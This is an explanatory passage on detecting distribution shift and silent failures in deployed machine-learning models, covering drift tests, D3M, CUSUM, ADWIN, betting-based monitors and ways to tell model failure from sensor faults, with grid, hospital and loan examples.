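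Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. They applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to a combination of image features and model outputs, and artificially raised the share of male patients. With 4,000 X-rays, the p-value fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%, but with 500 it never fell below 0.1. Sensitivity also varied between age groups, which the researchers could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65 to do so. A control room that receives one record every half-hour would need 83 days to collect 4,000, and the season would have changed by then.

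### Shift without harm

In the same hospitals, the arrival of COVID-19 changed the X-rays enough to trigger the test, with some delay, but the model's average AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients with a condition above those without, stayed about the same. Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless shifts. They trained a model on pictures of objects taken from one side and tested it on pictures taken from the other. Their shift tests easily detected the difference, but the model was just as accurate. They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. With enough data, almost any difference is statistically significant, and this shift had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ but a negligible effect on accuracy.

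Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested two ways of monitoring a neural network that reads X-rays. The network turns each X-ray into a long list of internal numbers, and its final layer turns those into probabilities of disease. The researchers changed the internal numbers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so the probabilities stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the probabilities raised none.

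They then applied 30 ordinary changes, such as blur and lower contrast, to the images. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To predict how much the error of the model's probabilities would rise, the internal signals were no better than always guessing the average rise, whereas three output-based signals were better. But an internal signal was the best guide to how much worse the model would rank patients. A deployer therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a monitor. (Both models in the study ranked patients less accurately than the researchers' own minimum standard, so the exact figures may not apply to better models.)

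### Why inputs cannot reveal accuracy

Harm can also occur without any detectable shift. Suppose a model predicts demand of 40.0 GW for next Tuesday evening from the temperature, cloud cover, hour and weekday. If people behave as usual, demand is 40.0 GW. If an emergency text persuades them to switch things off, demand is 37.6 GW, but the model's inputs and prediction are the same.

Any method that estimates the model's error from the training data, the new inputs and the model's outputs must give the same estimate in both versions, because all of these are identical. The true error is 0 in the first version and 2.4 GW in the second, so any estimate is wrong by at least 1.2 GW in at least one of them. The best possible estimate, 1.2 GW, is wrong by 1.2 GW in both. Data from more evenings would not help, because the inputs would still be identical in the two versions.

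Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions, and every outcome matches its prediction in one world and is the opposite in the other. Its accuracy is 100% in the first world and 0% in the second, so any single estimate of it is at least 50 percentage points off in one of them.

The argument doesn't apply to the 17:00 meter reading, which is early evidence of demand itself, or to monitors that use outcomes as they arrive. Methods without such evidence do have trouble with concept shift in practice. The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes one detector that works without outcomes. It gave fewer false alarms than similar methods but was less accurate at detecting concept shift than a method that used outcomes.

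To estimate accuracy before outcomes arrive, a deployer has to make an assumption that rules out one of the two Tuesdays, usually that P(y|x) has not changed. The deployer can then estimate accuracy on familiar inputs by reweighting the model's past errors to match the new mix of evenings. This doesn't work at 40 °C, because there is no record of the model's errors at that temperature.

If some outcomes can be obtained at extra expense, the deployer can check a few instead of relying on assumptions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the records that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently marks as new. In their experiments, checking 0.1% to 1% of the sample was enough to approximate the model's accuracy well. For the transformers, this would mean opening the few with the most unusual readings. Because those few are not typical, the result is more useful as a warning than as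 an estimate for the whole fleet.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier usually gives each answer a probability, called its confidence. If these probabilities are calibrated, then answers with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and the average confidence equals the expected accuracy. Suppose the model that looks for transformer faults gives 600 answers with 95% confidence and 400 with 70%. Its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. If next month's readings are more ambiguous, with 300 answers at 95% and 700 at 70%, the expected accuracy falls to 77.5% before anyone has opened a transformer to check.

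The method assumes that the probabilities are still calibrated on the new data, which is close to assuming that nothing important has changed. In the ageing fleet described earlier, the model still gives a 17% chance of a fault for a reading that now implies 51%. It therefore predicts "no fault" with 83% confidence but is right only 49% of the time on such readings, and the average confidence does not reflect this drop in accuracy.

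A variant needs only the ranking of cases by confidence to be stable. If the model was 85% accurate on old data, the engineer finds the confidence level that 85% of old cases exceeded, and uses the share of new cases above that level as the estimated accuracy on new data. But this method also fails for the ageing fleet, because the model's confidence for each reading stays the same while its accuracy falls.

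### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several models that fit the old data equally well and compare their predictions on the new data. On the 40 °C evening, a model that continues the straight line predicts 40.0 GW, and one in which demand levels off predicts 37.6 GW. The 2.4 GW difference is a reasonable sign that the old data do not determine the answer. On a familiar 28 °C evening, the two predictions match. They would still match after an emergency text, even though both would be wrong.

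Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this idea into an alarm called D3M. It works for models that choose among categories, so the control room could use it for transformer faults but not directly for gigawatts. It has three stages:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each category instead of a single score. The average over this range gives the model's normal answer, and random draws from it give alternative answers.
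2. Take a batch of m old records that were not used in training. Draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers, calculate how often each set differs from the normal answers, and keep the highest of the 5,000 rates. Repeat this for 1,000 batches and store the results.
3. In live use, collect m new inputs and calculate the highest disagreement rate in the same way. Raise an alarm if it falls in the top α of the stored rates, for example the top 10%.

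If the inputs have not changed, the false-alarm rate is about α by design. With α at 10% and batches of 200 half-hours, that is about nine false alarms a year. Monitoring needs only the stored rates, not the training data, which helps hospitals that may not keep patient records on every device.

### What D3M guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues prove results for an idealised version of the method, with yes-or-no outcomes and an unchanged P(y|x). This version searches every model of a given type whose error rate on old data is at most ε, a limit the deployed model also meets, instead of drawing alternatives at random. They call a shift "deteriorating" if at least one of these models disagrees with the deployed model more often on new inputs than on old ones.

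If no model does, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the shift is deteriorating, the outcome depends on the highest disagreement rate that any of the models reaches. When this maximum is higher on new inputs than on old ones, the idealised version can detect the shift with a high probability, and the number of new inputs it needs is roughly proportional to

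(d + ln(1/β)) / (ξ − 2ε)²

where d measures how flexible the set of models is, β is the accepted chance of a miss, and ξ is the largest rise in disagreement for any single model. A larger rise therefore requires fewer inputs, and so does a more accurate deployed model.

When the maximum disagreement rate does not rise, the detection rate is about the same as the false-alarm rate, however many inputs arrive. Suppose one alternative model disagrees with the deployed one on 2% of old inputs and 8% of new ones, while another disagrees on 10% of old inputs and 3% of new ones. The maximum falls from 10% to 8%, so there is no alarm, even though the first model's disagreement rate has quadrupled. Training the deployed model better makes this less likely, because a lower ε excludes alternatives that disagree a lot on old data.

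A shift can count as "deteriorating" even if accuracy doesn't fall. If demand did follow the straight line up to 40 °C, the alternative models would disagree with the deployed model even though it was right. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which "deteriorating" does mean that accuracy falls, but no real shift can meet it. The disagreement rate would have to rise by at least twice the total variation distance, which is the most that the probability of any set of inputs differs between the old and new populations. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so the disagreement rate can't rise by more than that distance. A D3M alarm is best read as evidence that the old data no longer determine how accurate the model is.

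### D3M on hospital data and benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 14 days from about 900 features. They trained the model on data from patients before mid-2017 and ran it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model lost little or no accuracy, even in the first months of the pandemic, and D3M had a low false-alarm rate compared with the other methods.

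Another test used a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and gradually added patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. The model's accuracy fell clearly, and D3M raised an alarm. Every other method in the comparison did too, so this is a weak test of D3M in particular.

Differences between the methods are clearer on three public datasets where the model is known to be less accurate on the new data. The new data are heart patients from different hospitals, a second collection of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data (Camelyon17). The comparison includes Detectron, an earlier method that has to keep the training data because it retrains models to disagree each time it checks a batch. The table shows the share of batches that raised an alarm.

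| Method | Inputs per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on model outputs | 50 | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier, old versus new | 50 | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 50 | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| D3M | 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The classifier test was the best method on the heart data but almost useless on the photographs, where it raised fewer alarms than a 10% false-alarm rate would produce. D3M was more consistent, but its results with small batches were unstable. On the heart data with 50 patients, the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points.

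D3M's figures are probably optimistic because the researchers chose its settings partly for a high detection rate on the shifted data, and a deployer cannot tune an alarm on a shift before it happens. The average includes only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on old data, but a deployer could make that check too.

There is little evidence from live use for monitoring methods in general. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that researchers usually don't know when a real data stream changed, so they insert artificial changes and score detection methods against those. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate the monitoring in live production. They also found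 that most of the evidence on monitoring generative AI, which includes language models, comes from vendors and other sources outside academic journals.

### The model's own uncertainty as a warning

A model may not become less confident when its input differs from its training data. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested this in *Trust Issues* with models that predict deaths in intensive care. They left certain groups out of the training data, such as patients with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment, and checked whether the models were more uncertain about them. None of the methods they used to measure uncertainty could reliably tell the unfamiliar patients from the familiar ones, except for newborns, the most unusual group.

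They also multiplied one input at a time by 10 to 10,000, as a unit error might. For most of the neural networks, uncertainty fell as the values became more extreme, so it was worse than chance at identifying the corrupted inputs. This is probably because many networks are made of straight-line pieces and extend the last piece indefinitely. An enormous input then produces an enormous score, which the network converts to a probability close to 0 or 1.

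Uncertainty is more useful when examined over many cases. One method in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison applied a KS test to the uncertainty of an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. It detected 13% to 33% of the harmful shifts with batches of 10 inputs, depending on the dataset, and 64% to 82% with batches of 50. That could help a hospital that reviews its model every week, but the operator at 17:00 has only a single prediction, with a stated error of 0.8 GW.

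For that operator, checking the inputs directly is more promising. Ulmer and colleagues found that simple models of the input data, which measure how unusual a record is and ignore the prediction, detected the absurd values that most of the networks missed. These models still failed to detect most of the unfamiliar patient groups, whose individual values were often ordinary. A 40 °C evening is much easier to detect because the hottest evening in the training data was 36 °C, and software can compare the two temperatures before the operator sees the prediction.

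## Detecting shift from outcomes as they arrive

When people change their habits, a model's inputs and outputs can still look normal, and the change shows up only in the outcomes. The control room learns the actual 18:00 demand the same evening, so each day adds one forecast error. Any single error may be due to chance, so the engineer has to decide how much accumulated error justifies an alarm.

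### Adding up forecast errors

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. Let z be the standardised error, which is the prediction minus the outcome, divided by the model's standard error of 0.8 GW. After each day's outcome, the engineer updates a running total

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S is above 5. Suppose S is at zero and the model then predicts too much demand four days in a row:

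| Day | Prediction too high by | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 GW | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.68 GW | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.20 GW | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.92 GW | 2.4 | 5.8 (alarm) |

No single error here is alarming, and a rule that waits for an error beyond three standard errors would still be silent.

If the model is sound, z averages zero, and subtracting 0.5 each day brings S back down after chance errors raise it. Taking the maximum with zero keeps S from going negative during a good month, which would delay the detection of later errors. If predictions average one standard error too high, S rises by 0.5 a day on average and reaches 5 in about ten days. A second sum, with −z in place of z, detects predictions that are too low.

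JMP, a maker of statistics software, gives the average number of days until an alarm (the average run length) for these settings. The figures are for both sums together and are compared with those for a Shewhart chart, which reacts only to single errors beyond three standard errors.

| Lasting bias in the model | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm is false) | 370 days | 465 days |
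| 0.4 GW | 155 days | 38 days |
| 0.8 GW | 44 days | 10.4 days |
| 1.6 GW | 6.3 days | 4.0 days |
| 2.4 GW | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |

The CUSUM detects small lasting biases much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, so some control rooms might use both. Even with an average of 465 days between false alarms, the chance of at least one in any year is better than even. Lowering the alarm level from 5 to 4 would cut the delay for a 0.8 GW bias from 10.4 to about 8.4 days, but false alarms would come about every 170 days. Detecting the bias two days sooner is worth the extra false alarms if each one uses an hour of an engineer's time, but probably not if each one takes the model out of service.

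These figures assume that the standard error is 0.8 GW. If it is actually 1.0 GW, the same chart raises an alarm about every three months even when the model is unbiased. The figures also assume that each day's error is independent of the previous day's, but a hot week can push every day's error in the same direction. It is safer to run the chart on a few past years of errors and choose an alarm level that would have produced a tolerable number of alarms.

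### The French lockdown of spring 2020

The first COVID-19 lockdown would have been an easy case for this chart. If errors follow a bell curve, the 1.39% average error of Obst and colleagues' French model before lockdown corresponds to a standard error of 1.74%. A steady overestimate of 4.83%, the model's average error in the first month, is then 2.8 standard errors, which adds 2.3 to S each day, so the alarm comes on the third day. (This is a rough calculation, because it treats a monthly average as if it were each day's error.)

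People already knew that France was in lockdown, so the errors were more useful for showing how far demand had fallen below the model's predictions. A forecaster could subtract the recent average error from the next prediction. But that correction becomes a mistake once people go back to work, and a gradual return to normal is harder to detect than the lockdown itself. If demand recovered overnight and the forecaster kept subtracting 4.83%, the second sum would raise an alarm after another three days. If recovery had so far left the corrected prediction only 0.87% too low, which is half a standard error, the alarm would take an average of 38 days.

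A forecaster who corrects the model every day should also chart the errors of the uncorrected predictions. A good correction keeps the final errors small, so a chart of those alone would not show how wrong the underlying model still is.

### DDM and ADWIN

The drift detection method (DDM) is for models whose answers are either right or wrong. It tracks the error rate since monitoring began and records the lowest level reached. Suppose the transformer model's lowest error rate is 10%, reached after 400 cases. The standard error of that rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 1.5 percentage points, and DDM raises an alarm when the current rate plus its own standard error exceeds 10% + 3 × 1.5% = 14.5%. If the model's error rate on new cases jumps to 30%, the alarm comes after about 70 more cases. If the jump comes after 4,000 cases at the 10% rate instead of 400, the alarm takes about 200 more, because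 the new errors are averaged over a longer history.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) discards old data so that they don't dilute recent errors. It keeps a window of recent errors, splits it at many points, and compares the average error before and after each split. If the two averages differ by more than chance would likely explain, it drops the older part and signals a change. While it detects no change, the window grows, which makes small changes easier to detect.

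*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) compared these methods with a new one, PITMonitor, on 10,000 simulated streams. Each stream had 2,500 predictions before an abrupt change and 2,500 after it, and monitoring stopped at the first alarm. The existing methods used a software library's default settings. Page–Hinkley is related to the CUSUM, and KSWIN repeats a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as new data arrive.

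| Method | False alarm before the change | Change detected | Average delay, in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% | 405 |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 2.9% | 16 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1 |

Page–Hinkley's result probably reflects its settings more than the method, since a cumulative sum needs an alarm level that suits the size of the errors. DDM was also at a disadvantage, because it needs predictions marked right or wrong and the model predicted a number. Farran therefore counted a prediction as wrong if its error was larger than the median error in training.

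ADWIN clearly did best, and was best again when the change began in one part of the input range and spread. It detected that change after 115 predictions on average, compared with 1,919 for PITMonitor, while DDM missed it in most streams. ADWIN's weakness is that its limit on false alarms applies to each window, so a false alarm becomes more likely as the stream gets longer. The 0.9% figure is for 2,500 predictions and would be higher for 250,000.

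### Why a daily test raises false alarms

KSWIN's 97% results from repeated testing. An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If each day's new data are tested separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51% after two weeks and practically 100% after a year. Testing all the data so far each day makes successive tests overlap, which slows the growth in false alarms but does not stop it.

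In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found the same problem in monitoring language models that grade other models' answers. A common practice is to compare recent grades with human ones and repeat a test at the 5% significance level whenever a new grade arrives. In Li's experiments, this raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among all future tests, with each test getting less than the one before. A standard scheme gives the test on day i a level of 5% × 6 / (π²i²), which adds up to 5% over an unlimited number of days. But by day 100, the p-value has to be below 0.000003. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out that such corrections lose statistical power unnecessarily because they ignore how much successive tests overlap.

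### Betting against the model

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often someone checks it. It is usually built from a series of bets. An engineer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets each day that the model has become worse, at odds that would be fair if the model were still sound. The engineer raises an alarm if the money reaches 20 units. If the model is sound, the money doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

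For the control room, one such bet multiplies the money by e^(z − 0.5) each day. This factor averages exactly 1 if the errors follow a bell curve around zero with the stated standard error. Over the four bad days in the table, the money grows to 3.7, 18, 49 and then 330, passing 20 on the third day.

The exponents are the same numbers that the CUSUM adds up, so S is the logarithm of the money, except that the CUSUM tops the money back up to 1 whenever it falls below. Because of these top-ups, the CUSUM has no lifetime limit on false alarms. They are still needed, because a typical day with a sound model divides the bettor's money by e^0.5. Without top-ups, 100 such days would leave far too little for four bad errors to matter.

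Farran's PITMonitor solves this by dividing the starting money among bets that begin on different days, with a share of 1 / (t(t + 1)) for day t. If the control room did the same with the bets above, the bet beginning on day 100 would start with 1/10,100 and would have to grow about 200,000-fold to reach 20 on its own. With errors as large as those in the table, that would take about nine days instead of four. Five extra days of bad forecasts seem like a lot for a power grid to accept in exchange for a lifetime guarantee, but a bank that has to call in outside reviewers after every alarm might gladly accept the delay.

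Podkopaev and Ramdas use betting to test directly for harm. The engineer chooses a tolerance, say a rise of 5 percentage points in the error rate, and the procedure is:

1. Measure the error rate on old data and calculate an upper limit for the true rate. If the model is wrong in 10% of 1,000 old cases, the limit might be 12.5%.
2. After each new outcome, calculate a lower limit for the live error rate that holds at all times at once.
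3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds 12.5% + 5% = 17.5%.

A shift that leaves accuracy intact therefore rarely triggers an alarm. In one of their experiments, they altered images of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits sideways or up and down reduced accuracy enough to raise an alarm consistently, although people can arguably read moved digits more easily than digits altered in the other ways.

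If the error rate may drift over time, the test uses the average since monitoring began, so older results dilute recent ones, as they do in DDM. If the error rate is 10% for 300 days and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 180 days to reach 17.5%. Starting a new test every day avoids this, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. With each test at the 5% level, the guarantee is only that false alarms will be at least 20 days apart on average.

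### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale is also a series of bets, but the bets are on how each error ranks among the others, so the errors need not follow a bell curve. The engineer compares each new error with past ones and calculates p, roughly the share of errors that are at least as large. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If today's error is larger than 98 of the last 99, p is about 0.015.

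*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. A bet on large errors uses −1, so a p of 0.015 multiplies the money by 1.485. No single outcome can multiply it by more than 1.5, so reaching an alarm level of 20 takes at least eight outcomes, however extreme they are.

An ordinary conformal martingale may raise an alarm for any change, including a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues therefore give more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs. If the model now sees more hot evenings, they rank its new errors mainly against old errors on hot evenings. An alarm then means either that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or that the new inputs are too unusual for reweighting to work. A second martingale that uses only the inputs helps to separate these explanations. If it has also detected a change, the likely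 cause is extreme inputs, as on the 40 °C evening. If it has not, the likely cause is concept shift. (Early versions of the paper left out an assumption that the theory needs. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and report that their experiments are unaffected.)

Researchers changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three public datasets and counted how many outcomes each method needed to detect the change. On bicycle-hire data, their martingale needed 190 outcomes on average, compared with 603 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test at the same 1% lifetime false-alarm rate. The results were similar on the other two datasets (116 against 537 and 173 against 803). Under a weaker guarantee, which limits only how often false alarms occur on average, the martingale had no advantage on the bicycle data (156 against 154).

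In the control room, 190 half-hourly outcomes would arrive in four days. However, the theory requires that the order of the errors carry no information, and a demand forecast that is 1 GW too low at 18:00 will probably be too low at 18:30 as well. Using one error per day comes closer to meeting this requirement, but collecting 190 of them would take six months.

### A wrong level or a wrong relation

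An alarm may mean only that outcomes have risen or fallen overall. When interest rates fall, many American homeowners refinance and repay their mortgages early. A model that predicts which loans will be repaid early then underestimates the total, even if it still ranks the loans as well as before. If the ranking still holds, raising the overall level of the predictions would be enough.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, tests the level and the relation separately. For the relation, Xu takes the month's number of early repayments as given and checks whether the loans with high scores were the ones repaid early. Changes in the total cancel out, and Xu sets the bets so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

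Xu applied this to 20,000 loans a month from January 2016 to August 2025, using one model retrained every year and another left as it was in 2015. The level test raised an alarm for both models in January 2018, but the test for a weaker relation never raised one. A more sensitive rule, which compares estimates of the relation from different starting months, can signal improvement as well as decline. It signalled a weaker relation for the old model in April 2018 and a stronger one for the retrained model in August 2019. It guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 months apart on average, so these signals are weaker evidence.

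### Outcomes that arrive late

All these methods still work when outcomes are late, but the alarm is late too. If the control room had to wait three weeks for settlement metering, the CUSUM alarm on day 4 would come on day 25. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested longer delays with a simulated mental-health model. When outcomes were immediate, an alarm for falling precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) went off soon after the decline began. With realistic delays of months or years, it never went off during the simulation. Tests on the model's most important inputs found nothing either.

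The outcomes that arrive first may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 loans default at an even rate over a year, and a loan counts as repaid only when the year ends. After six months, the bank knows 25 outcomes and all of them are defaults, so an error rate calculated from those alone would be misleading. The bank can instead compare the number of defaults with the number it expects for loans of that age. If it expects 25 by month six and sees 40, the excess is about three standard errors, which is a strong warning six months before all the outcomes are known. This assumes that defaults happen at the usual time. If a recession brings defaults forward without adding to the year's total, the warning is false.

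A deployer can also pay to learn a few outcomes early. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true outcomes with many guesses from a second model. For example, suppose the second model's guesses imply that the fault model is wrong for 12% of 1,000 transformers. Engineers open another 50 and find that the fault model is wrong for 20% of them, but the guesses for those 50 implied 14%. The guesses were 6 points too low, so the estimate for the fleet is 12% + 6% = 18%.

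Zhang and colleagues use such estimates in a test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's and prove that the limit on false alarms holds however bad the estimates are. Good estimates reduce the uncertainty, so the alarm can come sooner. The method needs some true outcomes in every round, and the engineers have to choose at random which transformers to open, instead of opening the most suspicious ones.

### Outcomes that the model changes

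Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model correctly estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% chance of developing sepsis without early treatment. Doctors see the alerts and treat all 100 early, which prevents half of the cases, so only 20 patients develop sepsis. The expected number was 40, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the model's estimates appear too high by 4.1 standard deviations. A CUSUM would raise an alarm after two such groups of patients.

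If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, it will predict a 20% risk for such patients. If that is too low to trigger an alert, doctors won't treat the next 100 early, and 40 of them will develop sepsis. Early treatment can also hide a rise in risk. If a new infection raised the untreated risk to 80%, early treatment would bring the number of cases back to 40, and the original model would look accurate even though it predicted half the true untreated risk.

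No test in this section can correct for this, because the recorded outcomes do differ from the predictions in the first case and match them in the second. The hospital needs to know what would have happened without the alert. The most reliable way to find out is to withhold a random share of alerts. That is acceptable when a model chooses who gets a discount voucher, but hardly acceptable when it warns of sepsis. Checking patients who never triggered an alert is harmless, but it shows only how accurate the model is for patients it rates as low-risk. The hospital could also add treatment to the model's inputs and predict each patient's risk with and without treatment. That requires good treatment records and enough similar patients who went untreated, and there are very few such patients when doctors follow nearly every alert.

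Sometimes the deployer can measure the effect of its own action. NESO adjusts its accuracy figures for the demand reductions it pays for, as described earlier. If NESO predicts 40.0 GW, pays customers to save 1.5 GW and then records 38.3 GW, the error to enter in the CUSUM is 40.0 − (38.3 + 1.5) = 0.2 GW rather than 1.7 GW. The 1.5 GW depends on an estimate of what customers would otherwise have used, and any mistake in that estimate changes the calculated error by the same amount.

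## Telling a failed model from a failed sensor

A gap of −2.4 GW looks the same on the operator's screen whether the model has failed or the meters have. To tell which, the operator needs to know how often each one fails and needs evidence that would look different in each case.

### Bayes' rule in the control room

Suppose that in 97% of comparisons the model and the meters are both working normally. In 2% the meters have a serious fault, and in 1% distribution shift has made the model wrong. If both are working, a gap of at least 2.4 GW has the probability given earlier, 1.64% before rounding. A fault or a shift that moves one of the figures by about 2.4 GW would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, since random errors are as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the gap gives:

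- chance: 0.97 × 0.0164 = 0.0159
- meter fault: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0100
- shift: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0050

These add up to 0.0309, and dividing each by the total gives 51% for chance, 32% for a meter fault and 16% for shift. Although the gap is statistically significant, chance is still the most likely explanation, because working equipment is much more common than broken equipment.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figures. A company can estimate how often its meters fail from maintenance records, but large shifts are rare, so the 1% starting figure for a shift is closer to a guess. Doubling it to 2% raises the final probability of a shift from 16% to 28%.

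Waiting half an hour for another reading from the same meters would help rule out chance. It would do little to show whether a meter is broken or people's habits have changed, because both tend to last. A meter fault would still be about twice as likely as a change in habits.

### What a second meter adds

Now suppose a second set of meters, with its own instruments and data link, shows the same gap. If the first gap was due to chance, the model is probably about 1.5 GW too high, so the second meters would often read low too, say 60% of the time. If the first meters are faulty, the second set would show the same gap only by coincidence, say 5% of the time. If the model has failed, the second set should show it, say, 95% of the time.

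| Explanation | After the first gap | Second meters agree with the first | Second meters show no such gap | Second meters agree, but half of all meter faults affect both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 51% | 65% | 39% | 49% |
| Meter fault | 32% | 3% | 59% | 27% |
| Shift | 16% | 32% | 2% | 24% |

When independent meters agree, a meter fault becomes very unlikely and the other two explanations become more likely. The operator still doesn't know which of those two is right, but that hardly matters at 17:00, because the company should schedule about 38 GW either way. With two sound sets of meters reading 37.6 GW, inverse-variance weighting gives 38.1 GW if the model's standard error is still 0.8 GW, and 37.8 GW if shift has doubled it.

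The last column shows why independence matters. If the two sets of meters share a data link, and half of all faults occur in that link, their agreement reduces the probability of a meter fault only from 32% to 27%. If the second figure is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 32%. Shared causes can be hard to notice. The two sets might have excellent, separate instruments, but the same software might project both 17:00 readings forward to 18:00 using one assumption about the next hour. An engineer can remove that shared cause by comparing the 17:00 readings with the model's prediction for 17:00.

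### Voting and physical checks

When two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong. With three, software can take the middle value. If three meters read 37.6, 39.9 and 40.1 GW, the middle value is 39.9 GW, and it would stay there if the lowest meter failed completely and read zero. The average would fall from 39.2 to 26.7 GW. This method fails when two of the three meters share a fault, because the middle value then comes from a faulty meter. Three meters from different makers are safer than three identical ones because they are less likely to share a fault.

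An easier check uses the fact that the power entering a grid must equal the power customers use plus losses. Suppose the substation meters add up to 36.5 GW at 17:00 and losses are normally 0.8 GW. If power stations and undersea cables are supplying 37.3 GW, the meters are consistent with the supply. If they are supplying 39.7 GW, 2.4 GW is unaccounted for and the meters are probably too low. Grid frequency is another check. It rises when generation exceeds demand, so if metered demand suddenly falls by 2.4 GW while generation and frequency stay the same, the operator should suspect the meters.

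Neither check uses the model, so both still work when the model has failed. But both are imprecise. If nobody knows the losses to within 0.3 GW, the balance can reveal a 2.4 GW fault but not a 0.2 GW one.

### Checks on the data pipeline

A sensor may be fine while the software behind it is not. Leest and colleagues, in their study of shift with missing outcomes, divide such faults into three groups and list the records that would expose each:

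- Missing data. Software often fills a blank with a typical value before the model receives it, which hides the problem. The engineer needs a flag that records the blank before the software fills it.
- Stale data. A failed update can leave yesterday's figures in place. Recording the age of each figure would expose a 16:30 reading that the software has labelled 17:00.
- Inconsistent data. After a software update, the same raw reading may produce a different input, for example because one program has switched from megawatts to kilowatts. To find this, the engineer has to keep the raw readings and the software version alongside the processed figures.

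These checks don't need outcomes, so they work immediately, but the faults they find may not harm the model's predictions. A join that fails for half of all records matters little if the model barely uses the missing columns, but a slight delay in an important input can make the predictions much worse.

### Counterfactual model testing

To find out how much a known fault matters, Leest and colleagues recreate it in old data. Their method, counterfactual model testing, works like this:

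1. Use the pipeline's records to identify the fault, for example that age is now missing for 60% of customers.
2. Take old cases with known outcomes and damage them in the same way, by deleting the age for 60% of them and letting the usual software fill the blanks.
3. Give more weight to old cases that resemble the current customers, comparing them only on inputs that the fault has not affected.
4. Run the model on these cases and compare its answers with the known outcomes. This estimates how accurate the model is now.
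5. Repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference estimates what that repair would gain.

An engineer in the control room who suspects that a thermometer feed reads 3 °C too high could add 3 °C to past temperatures and rerun the model. If its predictions rise by 2.4 GW, that error can explain the whole gap. If they rise by only 1 GW, the engineer has to look for another cause as well.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on records from the music service described earlier. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100.

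| Simulated fault | Assume nothing has changed | Reweight old cases only | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Stale data | 11.4 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Inconsistent data | 11.3 | 10.2 | 7.6 |

The counterfactual test was best on all three faults, though an error of 7 or 8 points is still large. Across twelve other datasets with missing data, it cut the average error from 4.8 to 2.6 points. But for a model of loan defaults with missing data, it did worse than assuming that nothing had changed, with an error of 3.4 points compared with 2.9.

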